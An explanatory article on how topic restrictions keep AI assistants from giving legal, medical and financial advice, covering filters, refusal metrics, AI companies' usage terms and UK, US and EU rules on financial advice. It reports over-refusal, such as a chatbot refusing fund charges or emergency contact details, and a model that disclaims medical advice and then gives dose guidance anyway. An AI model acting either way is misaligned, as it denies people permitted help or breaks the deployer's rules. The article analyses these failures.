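# Keeping AI assistants from giving legal, medical and financial advice: how topic restrictions work and fail

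## What a topic restriction does and the two ways it fails

An AI assistant, or chatbot, answers questions in ordinary language. Most current assistants run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such a model can produce a fluent answer to nearly any question, including requests for regulated advice, which in many places only licensed people may legally give, such as whether to sue, how much of a drug to take, or where to put a pension. Organizations that offer assistants to the public therefore add topic restrictions, which are rules, however enforced, that the assistant must not give a certain kind of help.

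A topic restriction can fail in two ways. Over-refusal means declining all or part of a question that the rules allow the assistant to answer. For example, a customer asks what a fund charges each year, and the bank's chatbot replies that it cannot discuss investments. Under-refusal means giving help that the rules prohibit, as when the same chatbot tells the customer to buy the fund. Measures that reduce one kind of failure tend to increase the other, so an instruction that says only "no financial advice" is not enough.

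### One question on its way through a bank's assistant

Suppose a customer asks the assistant in a bank's app, "Should I move my pension into this fund?" Three other parties have a stake in the reply. The bank is the deployer, the organization that offers the assistant to the public. It often rents the underlying model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which trained the model and has its own rules for using it. A regulator, in Britain the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), oversees which firms may give financial advice and on what terms.

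The model reads the system prompt, which contains the bank's written instructions, before it reads the customer's question. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a document on how the company's models should behave, compares such instructions to the training manual that a customer-service agent studies before starting work. The agent uses the manual to answer customers but does not normally show it to them. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether assistants keep to an organization's own rules, includes policies for eight invented organizations. The policy for its invented bank lets the assistant give the published terms, rates and requirements of the bank's products, but forbids "any guidance constituting investment recommendations under securities law". From those instructions alone, the model has to work out whether the pension question asks for permitted product information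 or a forbidden investment recommendation.

The bank can also place filters before and after the model. A filter is a separate program that labels a question or an answer as allowed or not. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out both models and filters, describes the order of events in AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*:

1. The filter checks the customer's question against all of the bank's rules at once.
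2. If the question breaks a rule, the customer gets a message that the bank wrote in advance, and nothing from the model reaches the screen.
3. If the question passes, the filter checks the model's answer.
4. An answer that breaks a rule gives way to a prepared message, or has its sensitive details masked. An answer that passes goes to the customer unchanged.

The bank's definition of the forbidden topic determines whether the pension question passes the first check. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives a sample definition of investment advice that covers "inquiries, guidance, or recommendations about the management or allocation of funds" in pursuit of returns or other financial goals. The pension question clearly fits. A request to explain how a pension fund differs from a savings account may well fit too, because the definition covers inquiries as well as recommendations.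 One of the sample phrases to block is a question about whether stocks are a better investment than bonds, which any introductory textbook discusses in general terms. A bank that copied the sample unchanged would probably block many questions it is entitled to answer.

The customer sees only the reply, which may be the prepared message, a refusal in the model's own words, a partial answer or a recommendation. The customer cannot tell which component produced it, but the bank needs to know, because rewriting the system prompt will not help if the first filter stopped the question. The bank also wrote the prepared message before seeing the question, so it cannot use that message to tell this customer what the fund charges while declining to say whether to buy it.

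### Dedicated and general-purpose assistants

The bank's chatbot is a dedicated assistant, which serves one organization's customers on that organization's business. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose assistants, which take questions on any subject. A dedicated assistant can turn away questions on most subjects without becoming much less useful, and it can often pass the customer to a member of staff. People bring a general-purpose assistant all kinds of problems, such as a rent dispute or a rash, and there is usually no member of staff to take over.

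The legal position can differ as well. In its perimeter report of March 2026, which sets out what it does and does not regulate, the FCA noted that people increasingly ask tools such as ChatGPT or Claude for help with financial decisions. Those people are not receiving regulated advice, and they currently have no protection from the Financial Ombudsman, which settles complaints against firms, or from the compensation scheme for customers of failed firms. But a model deployed specifically to give financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter". The same sentence about a pension may therefore count as regulated advice from one assistant but not from another. This gives the bank a reason to restrict its assistant, while users of general-purpose assistants risk assuming they have protections that do not exist.

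### General information and personalized advice

Most restrictions on advice rest on a distinction between two kinds of answer. General information consists of facts and rules that are the same whoever asks. Personalized advice is a judgment or recommendation based on the asker's own circumstances. An example from each field:

- **Law.** The deadline for appealing against an eviction order is general information. Whether this tenant should appeal, given what the landlord's letter says, calls for personalized advice.
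- **Medicine.** A leaflet can list the common side effects of a blood-pressure drug. Whether a particular patient should double the dose depends on the patient.
- **Money.** What the fund holds and what it charges are the same for every customer. Whether to move a pension into it turns on the customer's age, other savings, debts and tolerance for loss.

The wording of a question does not always show which kind of answer it needs, and an assistant can often answer a personal question with general information. OpenAI gives an example in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. A user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The approved reply explains that this typically comes from a sudden drop in blood pressure, names the condition, lists common causes, suggests standing up slowly and says when to see a doctor. The disapproved reply is a single sentence that diagnoses the user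 with the same condition.

The distinction between general information and personalized advice is not always clear. A list of general facts chosen to suit one person's situation can amount to a recommendation. British rules now also have a category in between, "targeted support", which the FCA describes as suggestions for groups of consumers with common characteristics. Some personalized advice, such as recommending a holiday, doesn't need a licence. The exact legal boundaries vary by country and profession. A deployer may also forbid more than the law does, out of caution or because the subject is outside its business. Over-refusal and under-refusal are errors against the deployer's rules, regardless of what the law allows.

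### How this differs from a safety refusal

AI companies also train their models to decline dangerous requests, such as a request for help with a violent crime, but a rule like "no medical advice" has a different basis. Instructions for making a bomb are dangerous from any source, whereas a recommendation to move a pension into a cheaper fund may be excellent, and a licensed adviser could properly give it to a client. The restriction depends on who gives the advice and to whom. The law requires licensed advisers to be trained, imposes duties on them and gives their clients ways to complain. The client of an unlicensed adviser may have none of these protections.

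Choi and colleagues similarly distinguish universal safety, which covers topics such as violence and hate speech and applies in much the same way everywhere, from policies specific to one organization. Models do seem to handle the two differently. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models refuse, the models declined 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialized advice. Whether a model should have answered the other 53% depends on who was offering the assistant and under what rules, which can't be determined from the request alone, so the 47% figure is not a failure rate.

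A bank that rents a model also gets its maker's safety training, but it should not expect that training to include the bank's own restriction. Few people lose much when a chatbot is too careful about explosives, but questions about funds, fees and pensions are a large part of what a bank's customers want to ask, and the bank is allowed to answer many of those that sound like requests for advice.

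### Four outcomes and two rates

If each question is either allowed or forbidden, and the assistant either answers or declines, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The rules allow an answer | The rules forbid an answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant answers** | Rightly answered: it states what the fund charges | Under-refusal: it tells the customer to move the pension |
| **The assistant declines** | Over-refusal: it will not state what the fund charges | Rightly declined: it will not say whether to move the pension |

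Two rates summarize the table, one for each column. Recall is the share of questions that should be declined which the restriction catches:

recall = rightly declined ÷ (rightly declined + under-refusals)

The false positive rate is the share of permitted questions which the restriction wrongly declines:

false positive rate = over-refusals ÷ (over-refusals + rightly answered)

In testing, a "positive" is a case that the test flags, so an over-refusal is a false positive and an under-refusal is a false negative. Neither rate means much without the other, because an assistant that declines everything has no false negatives (100% recall) but a false positive rate of 100%.

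Recall and the false positive rate can mislead a deployer, even when read together, if the deployer forgets how many forbidden and permitted questions come in. In an invented example, a bank's assistant receives 1,000 questions in a month, 50 of them forbidden. The restriction catches 45 of the 50, a recall of 90%, and declines 95 of the 950 permitted questions, a false positive rate of 10%. About two in three of the assistant's refusals, 95 of 140, are therefore mistakes, even though both rates look respectable.

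The hard cases in the left-hand column are permitted questions that sound forbidden. Choi and colleagues wrote questions of this kind. In one, a user tells a health provider's assistant that a colleague has collapsed, clutching their chest, and asks for the number of the emergency cardiac unit and the right entrance for the ambulance. The user mentions symptoms but asks only for contact details and directions, so an assistant that replies that it cannot give medical advice commits an over-refusal during an emergency.

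### What a count of answers and refusals misses

Replies do not always fit one of the four categories, because the best reply often answers one part of a question and declines another. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks whether to buy a certain company's stock. In the approved reply, the assistant declines to give direct financial advice, mentions that broad index funds serve most people better than single stocks, and offers to give arguments for and against buying the stock. In the disapproved reply, the assistant declines and adds only that such decisions depend on goals, timeline and risk tolerance. A simple count would probably treat both as refusals, although the second withholds general information the user could have had.

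Mixed questions of this sort are common. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 human-labelled exchanges from one company's working chatbots. In 47.6% of them, more than one of the company's rules applied to the same reply. The chatbots got 29.0% of those wrong, compared with 9.4% where a single rule applied. Some of the rules covered matters other than advice, such as handovers to staff, so these figures are not error rates for topic restrictions. They do suggest that testing one rule at a time makes an assistant look better than it is. The paper's own tests specify what the reply to each question must contain and what it must avoid, and count an error if anything required is missing or anything forbidden appears. By that standard, both refusing a mixed question outright and answering it in full are errors.

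A reply can also decline and then supply the forbidden content. Choi and colleagues report a case in which a user asked whether to raise a blood-pressure drug from 10 to 20 milligrams. The model replied that it could not give medical advice, then explained that the higher dose could lower blood pressure further and described possible side effects. Counting refusals by searching for "I cannot" would have recorded this reply as a success. Under the labelling instructions in *WildGuard* (2024), a tool for moderating what models write, a refusal followed by an answer does not count as a refusal, but a reply that helps with some parts of a request and declines others does.

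This pattern seems to be common, but the available figures don't reliably measure how often it happens. Choi and colleagues put 61–65% of commercial models' failed replies to disguised forbidden questions into this class. But all three of their classes were kinds of violation, and another tally in the same paper fits badly with that. Averaged over the models, about two-thirds of all replies to such questions neither refused nor broke any policy. The scoring still counted these replies as failures because it required an explicit refusal. A reply that answered the pension question with the fund's published charges, and recommended nothing, could be among them, and many banks would be content with it.

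Last, an assistant may answer a permitted question and get it wrong. The customer asks what the fund charges, and the assistant says 0.4% a year when the true figure is 0.75%. A count of refusals would class this question as rightly answered, because the topic is permitted. The FCA warns of outdated and inaccurate information from general-purpose chatbots, and a dedicated one working from an old price list can make the same mistake. A filter for forbidden topics does not catch such errors, because it does not check answers against the correct figures.

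## What AI companies forbid and what their chatbots answer

A bank that pays to use an AI company's model accepts that company's terms of use, which include rules about legal, medical and financial advice. These rules bind the people and companies that use the model, but they do not describe how the model behaves. An AI company can forbid its customers to provide medical advice while its own chatbot answers medical questions. The bank therefore has to find out both what it has promised to prevent and what the model will do without added restrictions.

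### How OpenAI's rule changed

OpenAI has limited professional advice since at least February 2023. Its *Usage policies* (2023) prohibited tailored legal or financial advice "without a qualified person reviewing the information". Nobody could use the models to tell people whether they had a health condition or how to treat one, even with such a review. Companies with products for the public in these fields also had to display a disclaimer about the use of AI and its limits.

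OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), a single policy for all of the company's products and services, took effect on October 29, 2025. It prohibited the "provision of tailored advice" in any field where such advice requires a licence, such as law or medicine, without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The professional now needed a licence and not just suitable qualifications, but "involvement" is vaguer than "reviewing". It could mean reading every answer or approving a set of templates once. The policy dropped the separate ban on diagnosis and the requirement to display a disclaimer. The clause on tailored advice no longer named financial advice, but still applied wherever such advice requires a licence.

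The 2025 wording left unclear who was providing the advice. A tenant who asks ChatGPT whether to appeal against an eviction could be seen as only receiving advice, which breaks no rule, or as using ChatGPT for the provision of legal advice without a lawyer, which OpenAI could object to. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* read the clause as applying to people who act on ChatGPT's answers in ways that affect others. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) thought it meant that ordinary users relied on the answers at their own risk.

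The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), removes most of this doubt. It prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, again unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This clearly covers a company that runs an advice chatbot for tenants, but not the tenant, who neither builds nor offers a tool. The policy now also forbids customers to state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials or authorization.

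OpenAI probably reworded the advice clause on November 20, 2026, though its changelog does not mention the change. Bloomberg Government quoted the older wording in mid-November 2025, and the changelog then has no entry until October 21, 2026, when OpenAI announced the version that took effect on November 20. In between, ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of companies' terms, compared copies from June 29 and July 26 and found no material change. The July copy still had the old text of a related clause on high-stakes decisions, which OpenAI has since rewritten, probably at the same time as the advice clause. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) mentions clarified "requirements for high-stakes uses", which may or may not include the advice clause. OpenAI could instead have edited the clause earlier without announcing it.

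### What the current wording means for a deployer

The current wording covers both a bank that buys a finished chatbot from a software firm ("offering") and the firm itself ("building"). It is now hard for the bank to argue, as it might have under the 2025 wording, that the customer who typed the question was the one using the service. The rule also covers very small builders. Anyone can set up and share a custom version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI calls a GPT, and OpenAI's *Service terms* make the builder solely responsible, as between the builder and OpenAI, for what that GPT produces.

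The bank cannot tell from the clause alone whether it complies. Whether advice "requires a license" depends on local law, so the same chatbot could comply in one country and breach the policy in another. OpenAI also does not define "appropriate involvement". Having a licensed adviser read each recommendation, with the power to change it, before the customer sees it would presumably satisfy the clause. It is much less clear that having an adviser approve the system prompt and then sample transcripts each month would be enough. A bank that plans to work this way should ask OpenAI first.

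The rule on credentials applies even when professionals are involved. A clinic whose doctors check every reply still may not present the chatbot as a doctor.

In a separate clause, OpenAI in 2025 barred automating high-stakes "decisions" in areas such as finance, law and medicine without human review. The current text also covers actions, transactions and submissions, which matters for assistants that can act as well as talk. A bank's assistant that moved a customer's pension without human review could breach this clause even if it had never recommended the move.

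A deployer that breaks these rules may lose access to OpenAI's models, even if no regulator acts. But the rules don't make the model decline anything, so the bank has to build the restriction that its contract assumes. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, written by the law firm Baker Donelson for its clients, explained that under the 2025 version of the rules the tools would go on working as before and people could still ask them for legal, medical and financial advice. It recommended that companies review their existing AI products against the new terms and provide for oversight by licensed professionals.

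### The false report of a ban

Many people read the October 2025 policy as a description of what ChatGPT would do, and some lawyers celebrated. The betting platform Kalshi posted, "JUST IN: ChatGPT will no longer provide health or legal advice." It later deleted the post, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT From Giving Medical, Legal or Financial Advice* reported that the chatbot would now only explain principles and send people to a professional.

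Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied on X on November 3: "Not true. Despite speculation, this is not a new change to our terms." Singhal said the model's behaviour was unchanged, and that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would keep helping people understand legal and health information. Two weeks later, Bloomberg Government reported that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request.

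Singhal was right about the behaviour but slightly oversimplified what had happened to the terms. Although OpenAI had restricted tailored advice for years, it had changed the wording in the ways described above, and readers who compared the versions had reason to wonder what the changes meant.

People were confused because they read the usage policy as instructions to the model. The policy governs what customers do with the service, while the Model Spec covers how the models should behave. A deployer who reads only the policy will expect the model to refuse questions that it actually answers. If they read only the Model Spec, they may offer the public something that the contract forbids.

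ChatGPT goes on answering despite the clause, which the lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government saw mainly as protection against lawsuits. Anthony Davis, a specialist in legal ethics, said that a malpractice claim needs some kind of agreement to give legal advice, and that OpenAI's terms make one harder to show. Oliver Roberts of the firm Holtzman Vogel suggested that OpenAI could countersue a user for breaking the terms, but was unsure that the clause would work as a defence. The new wording seems to weaken the case for a countersuit, at least against people who asked only about their own affairs. The insurer Nippon Life has also used the policy against OpenAI, citing it in a lawsuit.

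### Anthropic's and Google's terms

Anthropic is much more specific than OpenAI about what a professional must do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to November 12, 2026, sets requirements for "High-risk AI Recommendations". These include:

- **Legal:** advising a person on their rights or on what to do in a specific matter, or preparing documents for them to sign or file.
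- **Medical:** diagnosing a condition, interpreting someone's symptoms or test results, or recommending a change of treatment or dose.
- **Financial:** a personalized recommendation to buy, sell, hold or choose among specific investments, and advice on a person's own taxes.

A qualified person must "meaningfully review" each such recommendation before it reaches anyone who might rely on it, and must have the authority to change it. That person needs relevant training or experience, and a licence where the law requires one, and remains responsible for the result. The recipient must also be told that AI helped produce the advice, so a financial adviser who drafts a recommendation with Claude has to tell the client, even after correcting and signing it.

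The requirements do not cover general information, such as what a law provides or how investing works, unless the assistant applies it to the person's circumstances. They also do not cover explanations of advice that a qualified person has already given. Claude could therefore help a customer understand a letter from a pension adviser, but could not add its own recommendation without review.

A customer who asks the bank's chatbot "Should I move my pension into this fund?" is asking for a personalized recommendation about a specific investment. Under these rules, if the bank uses Claude, it can either hold the answer until an adviser has read it or limit the chatbot to general information. Customers in a live chat expect a reply within seconds, and no adviser can review one that quickly. For most deployers, limiting the chatbot will be the realistic choice, so the contract in effect requires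 a topic restriction even where local law might not.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited these requirements to outputs that consumers see and exempted dealings between businesses. The current text instead applies to anyone who uses the models to make a high-risk recommendation, though it exempts internal drafts and business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual. It is less clear whether the requirements apply to someone who asks Claude about their own rash. The policy binds individual users of Claude's apps, and nobody reviews the answer before the user reads it, but the requirements seem to be written for professionals and companies.

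Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) apply to developers whose software sends questions to Google's Gemini models through its API. Developers may not use the API "in clinical practice, to provide medical advice", or in any way that needs clearance from a medical device regulator. The clause has no exception for review by a doctor. The terms don't ban legal or financial advice, but they include a notice not to rely on the service for it. They also don't cover direct use of Google's separate cloud platform, so whether they apply to a hospital depends on which Google contract it has signed.

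The differences are easiest to see in particular cases. The table assumes that no professional reviews the reply.

| What the deployer's chatbot does | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a customer to move a pension into a named fund | Forbidden where this requires a licence | Forbidden | No specific ban |
| Tells a patient to double a dose | Forbidden where this requires a licence | Forbidden | Forbidden, and review would not help |
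| Drafts an appeal for a tenant to file | Forbidden where this requires a licence | Forbidden | No specific ban |
| States the general deadline for eviction appeals | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A use with "no specific ban" may still be illegal or restricted by other rules. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids making misleading claims of expertise in health, finance or law in order to deceive people. It also requires human supervision of automated decisions in these fields that could seriously harm a person's rights.

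The companies also differ on disclosure. Anthropic requires every consumer-facing chatbot to tell users they are dealing with an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface, even if the chatbot never discusses anything high-risk. OpenAI's current usage policy contains no general requirement of this kind. Google forbids passing off AI output as human work in order to deceive.

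The general terms that Google (2026) put into effect on July 30 warn users of its own products, in capital letters, not to rely on them for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice, but do not ban them from seeking it. The terms also cap Google's liability, as far as the law allows, at $200 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who lost much of their savings by following a free chatbot's suggestion could therefore expect little compensation from Google.

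### Fewer warnings in the answers

Companies still warn about professional advice in their terms, but their models have largely stopped doing so in medical answers. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* summarizes a study of this change, first covered by MIT Technology Review. The researchers tested 2022 to 2025 versions of models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers. They asked the models 500 health questions and had them interpret 1,500 medical images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, then checked whether each reply warned that the model was not qualified to give medical guidance.

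In 2022, 26% of replies to medical questions had such a disclaimer, compared with about 1% in 2025. Every model's rate fell over the period. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok gave no warnings on the medical images, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models gave none in any reply. Google's models gave more warnings than the others.

The study's narrow definition of a disclaimer excluded advice to see a doctor, so a reply that told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance would count as having none. The fall from 26% to 1% therefore does not show that models stopped sending people to doctors. It also does not show that they became more willing to answer, because a model can give a disclaimer and then answer in full, as in the earlier case of the blood-pressure dose. The newest models in the study are now more than a year old.

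Still, a deployer such as a bank or clinic should not count on the model to supply a warning. If a contract or law requires one, the deployer can put it in the interface, where it will appear every time, though users may not behave any differently after reading it.

Refusals are no more dependable. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that models decline some requests for specialized advice and answer others, so a deployer that relied on a model's default refusals would get a mix of refusals and answers that followed none of the deployer's rules.

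The general warnings may also matter less as companies write separate terms for professional fields. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page now lists Financial Services Terms, which cover "Financial Plugins and ChatGPT for Financial Services". Google warns against relying on professional advice from its services, except where a service's own terms expressly permit it. A deployer therefore has to check the terms for the particular product it uses, because the company's general policy may no longer apply.

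## What the law counts as financial advice

OpenAI's usage policy restricts tailored advice that requires a licence, so a bank needs to know what local law counts as advice to tell whether its assistant complies. The main legal definitions of financial advice concern investments. A company generally needs no licence for a chatbot that helps with a household budget or explains how pensions work, though Britain has separate rules on advice about mortgages and debts. Answering "Should I move my pension into this fund?" is much more likely to count as regulated advice, and British, American and EU definitions differ slightly.

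### The two British tests

Article 53 of Britain's Regulated Activities Order covers advice to an actual or potential investor on the merits of buying, selling, holding or otherwise dealing in a particular investment. Advice can count even if the adviser knows nothing about the investor. A company that calls a named fund a good buy may therefore be giving regulated advice, and doing so as a business without authorization is an offence.

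A narrower test applies to "appropriately authorised" firms, meaning those already authorized for some other regulated activity. They give regulated advice only when they make a "personal recommendation" to take a step such as buying, selling or holding a particular investment. A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the person or bases it on that person's circumstances, unless it is issued exclusively to the public. A bank needs authorization to take deposits, so the narrower test would normally apply to it even if it has no permission to advise on investments.

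The FCA has published worked examples, mostly about websites, that apply both tests to the same conduct:

| What the firm does | Bank authorized for other business | Company with no authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Explains types of investment and lists funds without comment | Not regulated advice | Not regulated advice |
| Lets customers filter funds by an objective factor, such as "UK equity" | Not regulated advice | Probably not |
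| Rates funds by its own view of their value | Not regulated advice | Probably regulated |
| Filters funds by the customer's age, finances and family plans | Probably regulated | Probably regulated |
| Advises a customer, on request, which tax-free savings account (ISA) to invest in | Regulated | Probably regulated |

A chatbot easily moves from the third row to the fourth because customers tend to describe their circumstances. One who types in their age, debts and retirement date has given the assistant the kind of facts that make a recommendation personal. The way a firm delivers its opinion can also make it personal. In another of the examples, a firm drops a fund from its "Best Buy" list and writes to the customers who hold it, naming the replacement. The letter is a personal recommendation, but the same list in a newsletter on the firm's website is not. An assistant that looks up a customer's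 holdings before it replies is more like the letter.

### Information, opinion and the customer's question

*PERG 8.28 Advice or information*, part of the FCA's Perimeter Guidance Manual, says that information consists of facts and figures, while advice needs an element of opinion. Share prices, an explanation of a fund's terms and even a comparison of two investments' risks can all be information. They can become advice if the firm selects them in a way that would tend to influence the customer. In doubtful cases, the FCA asks whether an impartial observer who knew the context would conclude that the customer could reasonably have understood the statement as advice.

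Whether a reply counts as advice depends partly on the customer's question. When an investor asks for a recommendation, the FCA considers "any response" likely to be advice, whereas a factual reply to a factual question may be only information. If a customer asks a bank's assistant, "Should I move my pension into this fund?" and it replies with only three attractive facts about the fund, the customer could reasonably take that as a yes. It would be safer for the assistant to say first that it cannot recommend a fund, and then give the charges and risks in a balanced way.

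Common hedges do little to stop a statement from counting as advice. Under the same guidance, a firm can be giving advice when it calls an investment a very good buy but leaves the decision to the customer, even if it adds that it does not know the customer's financial position. Language models readily write sentences like these.

Advice to change nothing can also be regulated. The FCA's *PERG 8.29 Advice must relate to the merits* classifies typical recommendations. Telling a client to move money from fund X to fund Y is regulated advice, and so is telling the client to stay in fund X or to keep up the same monthly payments. Similar rules apply to personal pensions. An assistant that replies "I'd leave your pension where it is" has therefore given advice rather than declined to.

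General opinions usually fall outside the definition because they do not concern a particular investment. In Britain, answering whether stocks are a better investment than bonds would not normally require regulated advice, but AWS includes that question among its sample phrases to block.

### Targeted support and limited scope advice

Firms' fear of crossing this line leaves many customers without help, which is why the FCA created targeted support, available since April 2026. The FCA's *Supporting consumers’ pensions and investment decisions* (2025) sets out how it works:

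1. The firm defines a group of customers, called a segment, who share a financial need and, where relevant, other characteristics.
2. It prepares a suggestion that is suitable for that segment.
3. It matches a customer to the segment, using data it already holds or a few questions.
4. It gives the customer the ready-made suggestion, labels it as targeted support, and discloses the characteristics that define the segment.

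The FCA's *Advice Guidance Boundary Review* gives the examples of a firm suggesting an ISA to a customer who holds too much cash, or a more sustainable withdrawal rate to someone who is running down a pension too fast.

These suggestions would otherwise be personal recommendations. Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) (Providing Targeted Support) (Amendment)* explains that the law now treats them as a separate regulated activity. A firm needs permission to carry on that activity, so a bank without it cannot make its assistant lawful by having it say "people like you usually choose this fund".

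Even with permission, the bank could not always answer the pension question. The rules forbid firms from using targeted support to suggest consolidating pensions, which the FCA defines as combining several pots into one arrangement. But the bank could suggest changing the fund within a single pension, provided it had designed a segment for which the change was suitable.

Eight of the organizations that responded to the FCA's consultation saw a tension between targeted support and AI, because AI allows a high degree of personalization while the rules rely on groups. The FCA replied that it was comfortable with the rules as technology develops. Under those rules, a firm must not give a ready-made suggestion if it knows, or ought to know, something that indicates the suggestion may be unsuitable, and this includes anything the customer volunteers. Some respondents expected this to push firms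 toward digital-only services, presumably because customers volunteer less on a web form than to a person. But a chatbot that accepts free text creates a practical difficulty, because customers can volunteer information to it too. If a customer fits the segment but mentions a large debt halfway through the conversation, the chatbot has to take that into account.

The latest change concerns advice on a single decision. On December 2, 2026, the FCA's *PS26/27* (2026) set out final rules meant to make it easier for firms to offer advice of limited scope, which the FCA had previously called "simplified advice", as the trade publication Professional Adviser's *News editor's view* (2026) noted. Most of the rules take effect on June 2, 2027. Limited scope advice is still a personal recommendation and must still be suitable (Wraight, *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single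 money decisions*, 2026). But the firm can focus on the information relevant to the decision, without reviewing all the customer's finances or using a detailed questionnaire on attitudes to risk.

The new rules therefore make regulated advice less laborious, but they do not change where regulated advice begins. They make it more realistic for a bank that already has permission to advise to automate an answer to the pension question, but a bank without permission must still decline to answer. By December, only 19 firms had permission to offer targeted support, so most deployers must still limit their assistants according to the older distinction between information and recommendation.

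### The United States

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others, for compensation, on the value of securities, such as shares and funds, or on whether to buy or sell them. In a 1987 release, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) interpreted "compensation" as any economic benefit, so the Act can cover a company that doesn't charge separately for advice. The staff also counted advice on whether to invest in securities rather than other assets. The Act can therefore cover general opinions that British law leaves unregulated.

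The Investment Advisers Act excludes genuine newspapers and financial publications of general and regular circulation from its definition of an investment adviser. In the leading case, *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after his criminal convictions, but he went on publishing investment newsletters. These recommended particular shares but did not take account of any subscriber's portfolio or needs. The Supreme Court held that they fell within the exclusion because the advice was impersonal and the newsletters were genuine commentary that was not timed to particular market events.

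A list of funds that an assistant shows to every customer is somewhat like Lowe's newsletters, but a reply written for one customer who has just typed in an age and a savings balance is very little like them. A deployer that wants to rely on *Lowe* would need to keep the customer's circumstances out of the answer, and even then it would be extending a decision about newsletters to a very different product.

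The Act excludes most banks, as well as brokers whose advice is solely incidental to their brokerage business and who receive no special compensation for it. American banks often sell funds through an affiliated broker, so the deployer first has to establish which company in the group is answering the customer.

If the deployer is a broker, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest (2019) applies whenever it makes a "recommendation" to a retail customer. The SEC chose not to define the word precisely. It considers the facts of each case, including whether a message could reasonably be viewed as a "call to action" and would reasonably influence someone to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely the broker tailors a message to the customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. The regulation also covers advice to move a workplace pension into an individual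 retirement account. ERISA, the federal law on workplace benefit plans, has its own definition of investment advice, which a deployer would have to check separately.

### The European Union

MiFID II, the EU directive that has governed investment firms since 2018, defines investment advice as personal recommendations to a client, requested or not, about transactions in financial instruments. Better Regulation's *Article 9 Investment advice* treats a recommendation as personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on the client's circumstances. The recommendation must also concern a step such as buying, selling or holding a particular instrument.

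The British test for authorized firms has almost the same wording, because it comes from the same EU rules. MiFID II has no equivalent of the wider test that Britain applies to everyone else. It exempts people who give advice in the course of another professional activity and are not paid specifically for the advice, though it is uncertain whether a company could use that exemption for a chatbot.

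An assistant can give investment advice without learning anything about the customer, because presenting a fund as suitable for them is enough. "This fund would be right for you" counts as advice even if the assistant never asked the customer's age. Under EU rules, a firm that gives advice through an automated system remains fully responsible for checking that the advice is suitable.

### One question under three laws

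Suppose the customer asks whether to move a pension held as an ordinary pot of investments into a named fund. A British pension that promises a fixed income would come under stricter rules. The table shows how the law would probably treat five possible replies.

| The assistant's reply | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The fund charges 0.75% a year and holds mostly shares." | Information | Usually not a recommendation | Not advice |
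| "Over long periods, shares have usually beaten cash." | Too general to be regulated advice | Could be advice under the Advisers Act; usually not a broker's recommendation | Not advice |
| "We rate this fund as excellent value." | Regulated for an unauthorized company; for a bank, only if personal | Could be advice or a broker's recommendation | Advice only if personal |
| "At your age, I would move it." | Personal recommendation | Advice, and a recommendation if a broker gives it | Investment advice |
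| "I would leave it where it is." | Personal recommendation | Advice, and a recommendation if a broker gives it | Investment advice |

The third reply is the hardest to classify. A rating on a public web page is impersonal, but in a private chat, right after a customer asks what to do with their pension, it reads as an answer to that customer. A regulator could easily conclude that the firm had presented the fund as suitable. A bank that lets its assistant repeat published ratings should probably stop it from doing so in response to "should I" questions.

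The EU column is less certain for workplace pensions and pensions held through insurance contracts. Units in a fund are financial instruments under MiFID II, but other EU or national rules may govern the pension that holds them.

### The dispute over general-purpose assistants

In its perimeter report, the FCA said that people who use general-purpose assistants "aren't receiving regulated advice". The only reason it gave was that these tools "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice, research, or decision making".

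The solicitor Gareth Fatchett challenged the FCA's conclusion in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, arguing that it "deserves serious scrutiny". He described testing it by asking several widely available AI models for financial advice, but also acknowledged "genuine legal complications".

The FCA's guidance gives the challenge a good deal of support. Article 53 covers what someone tells an investor, and it contains no general exception for general-purpose tools. The wider test also applies to AI companies without authorization. If ChatGPT tells a user that a named fund is a very good buy, the reply looks like advice on the merits of a particular investment, even if it isn't tailored to the user's circumstances. The FCA has reminded unauthorized firms that they may not carry on any activity within Article 53(1).

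Under the FCA's *PERG 8.30 Medium used to give advice or information*, the medium should generally make no difference to whether something counts as advice. When software generates signals to buy, sell or hold particular investments, these are normally advice given by whoever is responsible for the software. The FCA has pointed at least one AI company to this passage, after the company asked whether it needed authorization for a tool that took notes and drafted documents for financial advisers. The reply of January 14, 2025 was published as *FCA Authorisation and Data Protection Considerations for Firms using AI* (2025) by the DRCF, a forum through which British regulators coordinate their work. In it, the FCA quoted the passage in full and left the company to decide whether it needed authorization.

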